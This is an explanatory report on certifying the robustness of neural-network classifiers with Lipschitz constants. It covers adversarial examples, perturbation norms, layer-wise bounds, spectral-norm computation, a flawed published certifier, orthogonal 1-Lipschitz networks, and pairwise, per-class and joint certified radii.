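# Lipschitz constants of multi-class classifiers and certified robustness

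## What a robustness certificate says, and what a Lipschitz constant is

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and predicting the class with the highest score. Research on certified robustness aims to prove that small changes to the input cannot change the prediction. Many of these proofs use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the scores change slowly and the highest score is well above the others, the input has to move some distance before another class can have the highest score. The Lipschitz constant can be used to calculate a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

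### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A network labels the picture correctly but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to approximate it. For every network and sample they studied, it found a change that worked and was hard to see. In one figure, AlexNet, a leading image network of the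 time, labelled a column of altered photographs "ostrich".

Such changes rarely arise by chance. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that linearity is enough to explain why very small changes to an input can change a classifier's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the input values, w·x, with n weights of average size m. Raising each input value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by εmn. This increase grows with n, although no single value moves by more than ε. A colour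 image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. On the image network GoogLeNet, a change of 0.007 per value, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to flip a label. The effect does not require a deep network, since a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when each pixel was moved by 0.25.

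### Why testing is not enough

Researchers soon proposed defences and tested them against the known attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been accepted at one major conference in 2018 and were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, so these attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. New attacks that worked around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

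After 2018, researchers began to test more carefully, using attacks tailored to their own defences, but this helped less than one would hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose creators had tried to test them this way, and found that no single attack strategy would have sufficed for all of them.

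Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A finite list of failed attacks cannot show that. This holds even for adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples and survived their examination. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, the training procedure needs the worst perturbation near each image but can only search for it approximately. It therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case error. The resulting network may be very hard to fool, but there is no proof that it is.

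### Margins, certificates and certified robust accuracy

A certificate proves robustness for one input at a time. The score function F maps an input x to K scores F_1(x), …, F_K(x), one for each of the K classes. The margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, and if no rival is named, the rival is the one with the highest score. A certified radius at x is a distance r together with a proof that no perturbation shorter than r changes the predicted class. The proof also covers perturbations that no known attack would find.

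Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is always certifiable, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the prediction switches) has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny, so the classifier may still be easy to fool.

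A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable. If a network confidently labels a cat "dog", a certified radius of 0.5 guarantees that every input within 0.5 of that picture is also labeled "dog". No current method can certify that a label is correct, since that would require knowing the true label when the prediction is made. The true labels of a test set are known, so researchers can measure correctness and stability together. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have a large enough radius, as do 5 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Its certified robust accuracy is 60%, because the 5 stable errors are not counted.

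This figure is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly, because a proof method may fail to certify a robust input. Attacks give an upper bound, since they may miss a perturbation that changes the prediction. When the two bounds are far apart, it takes more work to tell whether the network lacks robustness or the proof method is too weak to certify it.

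Using a Lipschitz constant is one of several ways to obtain a certificate. Formal verification expresses the network and the permitted perturbations as constraints for a solver, and the computation needed for an exact answer rises steeply with the size of the network. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. If a Lipschitz constant is known, a single ordinary evaluation of the network is enough to compute the radius.

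### How to measure a perturbation

"Shorter than r" has no meaning until one chooses a norm, a rule for the length of a perturbation. Three are in common use:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. For the perturbation (3, −4) it is 7.
- The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squares. Here it is 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.

An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel value change a little at once, as in the addition argument above. An ℓ2 limit bounds the overall size of the change, which can be large in a few places or small in many. Most Lipschitz certificates use ℓ2, and the rest of this report does too unless it names another norm.

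The usual test radius in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, is 36/255, or about 0.14 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. This odd number goes back to Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They had been certifying against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, that is, two of the 255 brightness steps of an 8-bit image, and wanted an ℓ2 ball of roughly the same volume. Their conversion was

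ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

with d the number of input dimensions. The result is 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. But a colour image has three values per pixel, hence 3,072 dimensions, and with that d the formula gives about 62.5/255. So the radius is best read as a convention that makes results comparable, with no special claim to mark where people begin to notice a change. It is small in any case. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, a perturbation of this length moves each by about two thirds of one brightness step; concentrated on a single value, it moves that value by 36 steps.

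In 2018, the residual network of Wong and colleagues labelled 61.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of just under 52% at radius 36/255. Their certificates came from a relaxed form of verification. For MNIST, the same conversion turned an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 into a radius of 1.58. Any two digits in that dataset lie at least 3.24 apart, so balls of radius 1.58 around them do not overlap and no two certificates can contradict each other.

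### The Lipschitz constant

A function F is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 from any starting point in any direction moves the output by at most 0.3. The constant depends on the norms used to measure input and output distances, and the two norms can differ, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their systematic review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

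For a single differentiable score, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant equals the largest ℓ2 length of the gradient at any input. If perturbations are limited in some other norm, the gradient's length is measured in the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector w is the largest value of w·δ when the perturbation δ has length at most 1 in the original norm. This is the most an attacker can increase a sum weighted by w with a perturbation of that size. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best choice is to move every value by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. The gain per unit is then the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual because the best Euclidean perturbation points along w. In general, ℓp and ℓq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

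The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is rarely available, but a certificate can use any proven upper bound instead. The bound also satisfies the inequality, though a looser bound gives a smaller radius. An underestimate would give too large a radius, and the guarantee would be false. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the layers of AlexNet in 2013 and noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

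In the literature, a "Lipschitz classifier" is one with a Lipschitz score function. The predicted label itself cannot be Lipschitz unless the classifier gives every input the same label. Two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be any small distance t apart, but their labels differ by a fixed amount, say 1 if the labels are the numbers 0 and 1. The ratio of output change to input change is then 1/t, which exceeds any L once t is small enough. The scores can still be Lipschitz because they do not have to jump at the boundary, where the two highest are equal.

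### The certificate for two classes

With two classes a single score f is enough: the classifier predicts one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then |f(x)|/L is a certified radius at x. For the proof, let x′ be any input where f has the opposite sign or is zero. Then

1. |f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)|, because f(x) and f(x′) do not lie on the same side of zero;
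2. |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, by the definition of L;
3. hence ‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)|/L.

So the sign cannot change any closer than that.

The linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ equals 10 at the input (2, 1). Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with ℓ2 norm 5, so the certified radius is 10/5 = 2. The certificate is exact for this linear score because f is zero at (0.8, −0.6), which is at distance 2 from the input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the Lipschitz constant is the gradient's dual norm, ℓ1, which is 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius shrinks to 10/7, about 1.43.

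Multiplying f by 100 would turn the score of 10 into 1,000 but leave both radii unchanged, because L grows by the same factor. A large score alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show this by comparing two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the usual test radius. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its output never changes by more than its input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

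For a nonlinear score f, the certified radius |f(x)|/L is usually smaller than the true distance from x to the boundary, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere and f is usually flatter than that somewhere along the way. The two are equal when |f| falls at the full rate L along the shortest path to the boundary, and some researchers try to design networks that do this.

A two-class classifier often computes two scores, and f is then their difference, F_1 − F_2, with one margin and one Lipschitz constant. With K classes, the predicted class i is compared with K − 1 others, and each difference F_i − F_j has its own Lipschitz constant, the pairwise constant L_ij. Someone who builds a network may instead know the joint constant L of the whole score vector, or a per-class constant L_i for each score. The margins can be read from the scores, but we still have to determine which constant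 belongs in the denominator.

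## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network below the class scores

Most of the constant in the denominator comes from the trunk, the layers that all classes share before the final linear layer produces the K scores. A trunk can have dozens of layers, and no simple formula gives its Lipschitz constant, so researchers usually bound each layer separately and combine the results.

### Assembling a bound from the layers

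A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and usually adds a fixed bias vector. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector and also its largest singular value. A convolution is also a linear layer, since it amounts to multiplication by a large matrix with repeated entries. Batch normalization is linear too once training is over, because it then rescales each channel by a fixed number. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that one can merge it with the neighbouring convolution and bound the two together.

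Activation functions sit between the linear layers. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative values with zero. This never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Some smooth functions have smaller constants. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Earlier papers had given 1 for both, which is a valid bound but makes the certified radii smaller than necessary.

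If g follows f, the constants multiply: f stretches a distance by at most L_f, and g stretches the result by at most L_g, so together they stretch it by at most L_f · L_g. If a network adds the outputs of f and g, the constants add. The addition rule matters for residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. A block x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L_g, so with L_g = 0.5, twenty blocks in a row have a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. (Stacking K scores into one vector follows a rule of its own, which depends on K.)

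Take a small trunk with two inputs and three linear layers, with ReLU after the first two. Suppose each layer just multiplies the two coordinates by fixed numbers:

- layer 1 by 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3;
- layer 2 by ½ and 2, so its spectral norm is 2;
- layer 3 by 4 and 1, so its spectral norm is 4.

The product bound is 3 · 2 · 4 = 24, but the true constant is 6. The first coordinate, if positive, grows by a total factor of 3 · ½ · 4 = 6, and the second by 1 · 2 · 1 = 2. The product is four times too large because layer 2 shrinks the coordinate that layer 1 stretches most, so no single perturbation is stretched by the maximum factor at every layer. A certificate that uses 24 instead of 6 gives a quarter of the radius.

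### Computing the spectral norm from the safe side

The spectral norm of a large matrix has to be approximated. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is an upper bound that takes very little computation, but it is too loose to be useful in a deep network. In the networks that Murray (2026) tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, the Frobenius norm and a similar shortcut overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. These errors multiply across layers, and the total overestimate reached a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

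Power iteration is the classical method for estimating the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1, and measures how much W stretches v. Each step turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 2. Starting from v = (1, 1), the measured stretch is 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997.

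All these values are below the spectral norm of 2, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A certificate needs an upper bound, so someone who stopped at 1.58 would divide the margin by too small a number and claim a radius 26% too large. The method is also slow when the two largest singular values are close together, and it can fail if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

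An underestimate does little harm during training, and Tsuzuku and colleagues run only one step per weight update. For certification they add a correction term, but with a single random start their theorem guarantees the error bound only with probability just over 20%. Using many random starts brings this probability close to 1.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) start from the matrix instead of a random vector and repeatedly replace it with its Gram matrix, WᵀW. This squares all the singular values, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the others. They take the Frobenius norm of the result, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undo the squarings by taking square roots. For the same matrix as before, the bound is 2.24 at the start,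 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two.

Delattre and colleagues prove that Gram iteration gives an upper bound at every step, so stopping early reduces the certified radius but keeps the certificate valid. In their tests, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each step of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. For convolutions, they use a Fourier transform to split the layer's large matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of these matrices' norms. This is exact only if the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, but most networks pad the edges with zeros.

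### Errors in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code of GloRo, a widely cited method that trains networks with their Lipschitz bounds and then certifies their outputs. GloRo computed spectral norms by power iteration, and a bug in the rescaling step made the computed norms far too small for layers with small weights.

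To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them certified as robust. Anyone could publish such a network online, and the certifier would wrongly certify it as robust.

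The code had two more flaws. It certified the output at any radius when all scores were equal, even though the margin was then zero. An attacker who knew the weights could search for inputs that produced such scores. For extremely small weights, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration in exact fractions and adds every truncation error to the bound. The certified radii were only slightly smaller as a result. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, the new certifier certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. The exact arithmetic was slow, taking hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

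Murray later ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the rounding error, with a machine-checked proof that the result never falls below the true norm. The computation for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds, and its bounds agreed with the exact ones to about ten digits.

Even a correct Lipschitz constant does not fully guarantee a certificate, because the theory assumes that the network computes with real numbers. A computer rounds, and a rounded output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so strictly speaking the network as it runs has no Lipschitz constant. This hardly matters for ordinarily trained networks, where Murray found false certificates only at radii of around a millionth or less, and none on test images at the usual radii. But someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates at much larger radii. Murray added a million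 to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant, so nearly all certificates remained. The rounding errors, however, grew by about six orders of magnitude, and 24 certified test images had a differently classified image within radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the same method invalidated 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total.

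To account for rounding error, Murray bounds it separately and requires the margin to cover it as well. This reduced certified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behaviour at higher precision raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

### How loose the product is

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much radius the product bound gives away in a network with no Lipschitz regularization. Write L for their layer-by-layer bound, L_global for the true constant and L_local for the steepest slope near the given input. Then

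margin / L ≤ margin / L_global ≤ margin / L_local ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

They estimated the ratio of each quantity to the one before it as 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. These multiply to about 82, so the certified radius was roughly one eightieth of the size of the perturbations that fooled the network. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first step, where the product of layer bounds replaces the true constant.

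These factors are estimates. Computing L_global and L_local exactly was infeasible, so Tsuzuku and colleagues used the largest gradients they found, which are lower bounds. The true L_global may be larger than their estimate, in which case the product bound is less than 39.9 times too large. The smallest perturbation is also uncertain, because the attack that found it may have missed a smaller one. The total of 82 is less affected by the sampling error, since for any one input the sampled constants cancel when the factors are multiplied.

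Training can close much of this gap. Tobler and colleagues included the bound in the training objective of their MNIST network, so gradient descent moved the weights toward values for which the bound is tight. At radius 0.3, the share of images that survived several attacks was only 1.72 percentage points higher than the share with a certificate. The same kind of training left a wider gap on CIFAR-10. Murray found that the product bound certified 46.1% of the test images at radius 0.141 and that attacks broke at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were undecided, which he reads as a sign that the bound is loose there.

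### Tighter bounds and their price

The product bound ignores how neighbouring layers interact, and the only property of ReLU it uses is that the slope is at most 1 in absolute value. It would be the same for an activation function whose slope ranged from −1 to 1, although ReLU's slope is never negative.

A method called LipSDP uses this extra information. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, state it for a network with one hidden layer, W₁ · ReLU(W₀x). One looks for the smallest number ρ for which some diagonal matrix T with non-negative entries makes the block matrix

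[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ ]

negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue. Then √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers can handle. For the first two layers of the example above, the product bound is 3 · 2 = 6, while LipSDP gives 2, which is exact. But the program grows with the number of neurons, and even solvers that exploit its structure cannot cope with large networks or run inside a training loop.

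Fazlyab and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise, LipLT. It rests on the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The part z/2 is linear, so one can multiply the neighbouring weight matrices together before taking the norm. The other part has a slope of at most ½. The bound is therefore

½ ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the product, because ‖W₁W₀‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖. In the example it gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 6 = 4, halfway between the true constant and the product. LipLT is less accurate than LipSDP, but it scales to much larger networks.

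Another option is a local bound, which covers only the inputs within some distance of x. It can be smaller than a global bound because the function may be much flatter there than at its steepest point. But it must be proven separately for each input, and it certifies nothing outside its region. The factor of 1.13 that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between the global and local constants suggests that the gain can be small, at least in their network and as far as sampled values can show.

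Exact computation is possible for small networks. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) represent the state of each ReLU with a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, then use a mixed-integer programming solver to search for the combination with the steepest gradient. Their method, LipMIP, handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. They do not expect it to work on large image classifiers and recommend it mainly for evaluating other methods.

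Computing the exact ℓ2 constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every network. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximation of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. These results concern the worst case, so a designer can still choose a network whose constant is easy to bound.

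### Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole trunk. One simple way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But the resulting matrix shrinks every direction except the most stretched one, and over many layers most of the signal can disappear. Orthogonal matrices, those with WᵀW = I, avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The product of their spectral norms is therefore the exact Lipschitz constant of the linear part of the network.

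An early approach added a penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖² in the Frobenius norm, to the training objective. Brau and colleagues show that with the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value s with s + ½s(1 − s²). A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But actual training also minimizes the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal, and a certificate for the network still needs a computed upper bound on the norm of each weight matrix.

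A parameterization makes the constraint exact. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal matrix Q, which the layer uses. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

A = θ − θᵀ, Q = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

Suppose θ has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.7). Then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so Q is a rotation. Q is orthogonal for every θ, because Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of Q is therefore (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and the factors in QᵀQ cancel to leave I.

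Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections. It also requires a matrix inversion at every training step. For convolutions, the network has to apply the transform separately at each frequency and convert back and forth with Fourier transforms, even after training. The matrix exponential of A is also orthogonal, but programs have to approximate it by a finite series.

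*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrices directly instead of using the formula. In two dimensions, this is like adjusting the angle of a rotation. An ordinary gradient step would change the four entries independently, and the result would no longer be a rotation. LipNeXt's optimizer first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. It then multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A (one with Aᵀ = −A). This exponential is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first three to five terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually enough to approximate it. The small errors add up, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

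Hu and colleagues also removed the convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of the channels by one position and relies on the orthogonal matrices for mixing. With these changes they trained networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. LipNeXt also uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

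Orthogonal weights preserve the signal, but ReLU loses part of it by setting all negative values to zero. GroupSort avoids this by dividing the values into small groups and sorting each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length, and it has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The absolute value |x| shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. Let the first layer map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which has norm 1. Sorting puts the larger value first and gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), also of norm 1, returns |x|. With ReLU instead, one of the two values becomes zero, and a last layer of norm 1 with weights (1/√2, 1/√2) returns only |x|/2, which halves the slope and therefore any margin.

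GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, though the known proof applies to the ℓ∞ norm. 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that such results exist only for functions with a single output. It is an open question whether they extend to functions with several outputs, such as a vector of K scores.

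### Why standard attention has no global constant

Attention is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models. It takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between tokens, so no fixed matrix describes the layer.

Two tokens with a single number each, a and b, are enough to show what goes wrong. If all the learned weights are 1, the new value of the first token is

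p · a + (1 − p) · b, with p = e^(a²) / (e^(a²) + e^(ab)).

At a = 0 the slope of this value with respect to a is ½ + b²/4. For b = 10 the slope is 25.5, and for b = 100 it is about 2,500. Since b has no upper limit, no single L works for all inputs. If the tokens have a maximum size, the constant is finite but can be very large.

Replacing the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them gives the attention layer a finite constant, but this bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Other designs replace nearly every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

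### Proven bounds and sampled estimates

For an ordinary pre-trained network, the proven bound is often too large to be useful. An alternative is to estimate the constant, for example by taking the steepest gradient among many sampled inputs. The sample may miss a steeper gradient, so the estimate, like one from an unfinished power iteration, lies at or below the true constant. Dividing a margin by it therefore does not give a certificate.

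*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to detect attacked inputs and refuse to classify them. If an attacker has changed the prediction by moving an input by at most ε, the attacked input must still be within ε of the decision boundary, so its margin is at most a fixed multiple of Lε. The system uses this bound as a threshold and refuses every input whose margin is below it. If the estimate of L is too low, the threshold is too low, and attacks can get through.

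They separate three levels of protection:

- *Fully certified* detection uses a proven bound on L for all inputs. The detector then refuses every successful attack within ε.
- *Conditionally certified* detection uses a local estimate L′. The guarantee holds only for those inputs where L′ exceeds the minimum value that the proof requires.
- *Empirical* protection covers attacks that the detector refused in tests but for which this condition failed.

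On a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, detection was fully certified. On VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, the detectors rejected every attack within the permitted distance, but only 62–82% of these attacks, depending on the setting, met the condition for certification. Taking the largest of several estimates raised the certified share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but the higher threshold also made the detector reject more harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that at ε = 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images on the ordinary VGG16, and still rejected 32.2% after adversarial training had enlarged the network's margins.

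## Three ways to turn Lipschitz constants into a certified radius

If a classifier predicts class c at an input x, the prediction can change only where one of the differences F_c − F_j falls to zero. The two-class certificate applies to each difference, so no perturbation shorter than (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj can make F_j equal to F_c. The smallest of these bounds over all classes j ≠ c is a certified radius for the classifier.

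This certificate needs the pairwise constant L_cj for every rival j. Someone who knows only the per-class constants L_i, or only the joint constant L, can use them to bound L_cj from above, which gives two more certificates:

- Pairwise: the minimum over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj
- Per-class: the minimum over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_c + L_j)
- Joint: (F_c(x) − the highest rival score) / (√2 · L)

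The joint certificate has the same denominator for every rival, so checking the runner-up is enough. The other two certificates require checking every rival, because a class with a lower score may have a larger constant.

### Where the sum and the √2 come from

A perturbation of length r can lower F_c by at most L_c · r and raise F_j by at most L_j · r, so the gap between them shrinks by at most (L_c + L_j) · r. This proves L_cj ≤ L_c + L_j.

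The joint constant limits the movement of the whole score vector to L · r, but it doesn't limit how that movement is divided among the scores. If only the rival score F_j changes, and it rises by L · r, the gap shrinks by L · r. An attacker can shrink the gap by √2 · L · r by lowering F_c and raising F_j by L · r/√2 each. The joint constant allows this because the squares of the two changes still add up to (L · r)².

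No other split closes the gap further. Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that F_c − F_j = (e_c − e_j) · F. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, gives

|(e_c − e_j) · (F(x) − F(x′))| ≤ ‖e_c − e_j‖ · ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖x − x′‖.

The vector e_c − e_j has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its length is √2 and L_cj ≤ √2 · L. Tsuzuku and colleagues published the resulting certificate as their Proposition 1.

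The factor cannot be smaller if only L is known. For example, if the scores of two classes are the two input coordinates, then L = 1. At x = (1, 0), the margin is 1 and the nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.5), which is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 away.

The factor changes for other norms. If we measure both the perturbation and the change in the score vector in ℓp, the factor is the length of e_c − e_j in the dual norm ℓq, which is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q). Brau and colleagues give the radius as margin / (2^(1/q) · L). *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the same radius as 2^((1−p)/p) · margin / L. The factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. In the two-coordinate example, L is 1 in all three norms, and the point (0.5, 0.5) is at distance 1 in ℓ1, 0.707 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞, so all three certificates are exact. In most networks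 L also depends on the norm, so the factor alone does not determine which norm gives the largest radius.

Massena and colleagues work on semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. Each pixel has its own K scores and its own certified radius. The joint constant is useful here because it limits the combined movement of all the pixels' scores to L · r. If two pixels each have an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, to change both predictions. Pairwise constants treat each pixel separately and would guarantee only 0.3.

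### How the three radii compare

Since L_cj is at most √2 · L and at most L_c + L_j, the pairwise certificate never divides a margin by a larger number than the other two do, so its radius is never smaller than theirs.

This ordering holds for the exact constants. In practice, all three are usually upper bounds, and the joint radius can be larger than the pairwise radius if the joint constant comes from an accurate method and the pairwise constants from a crude one. Every radius from a valid bound is valid, so one can compute several and keep the largest.

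The joint and per-class radii have no fixed order. Two linear classifiers with two classes each are enough to show this:

- With scores x₁ and x₂, the joint constant is 1 and so is each per-class constant. The joint certificate divides the margin by √2 and the per-class certificate divides it by 2, so the joint radius is larger.
- With scores x₁ and 0, the joint constant is still 1, but the per-class constants are 1 and 0. The per-class certificate now divides by 1 and gives the larger radius.

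The per-class radius is at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the joint one. This is because no single score changes by more than the whole score vector, so L_c and L_j are each at most L, and their sum is at most 2L.

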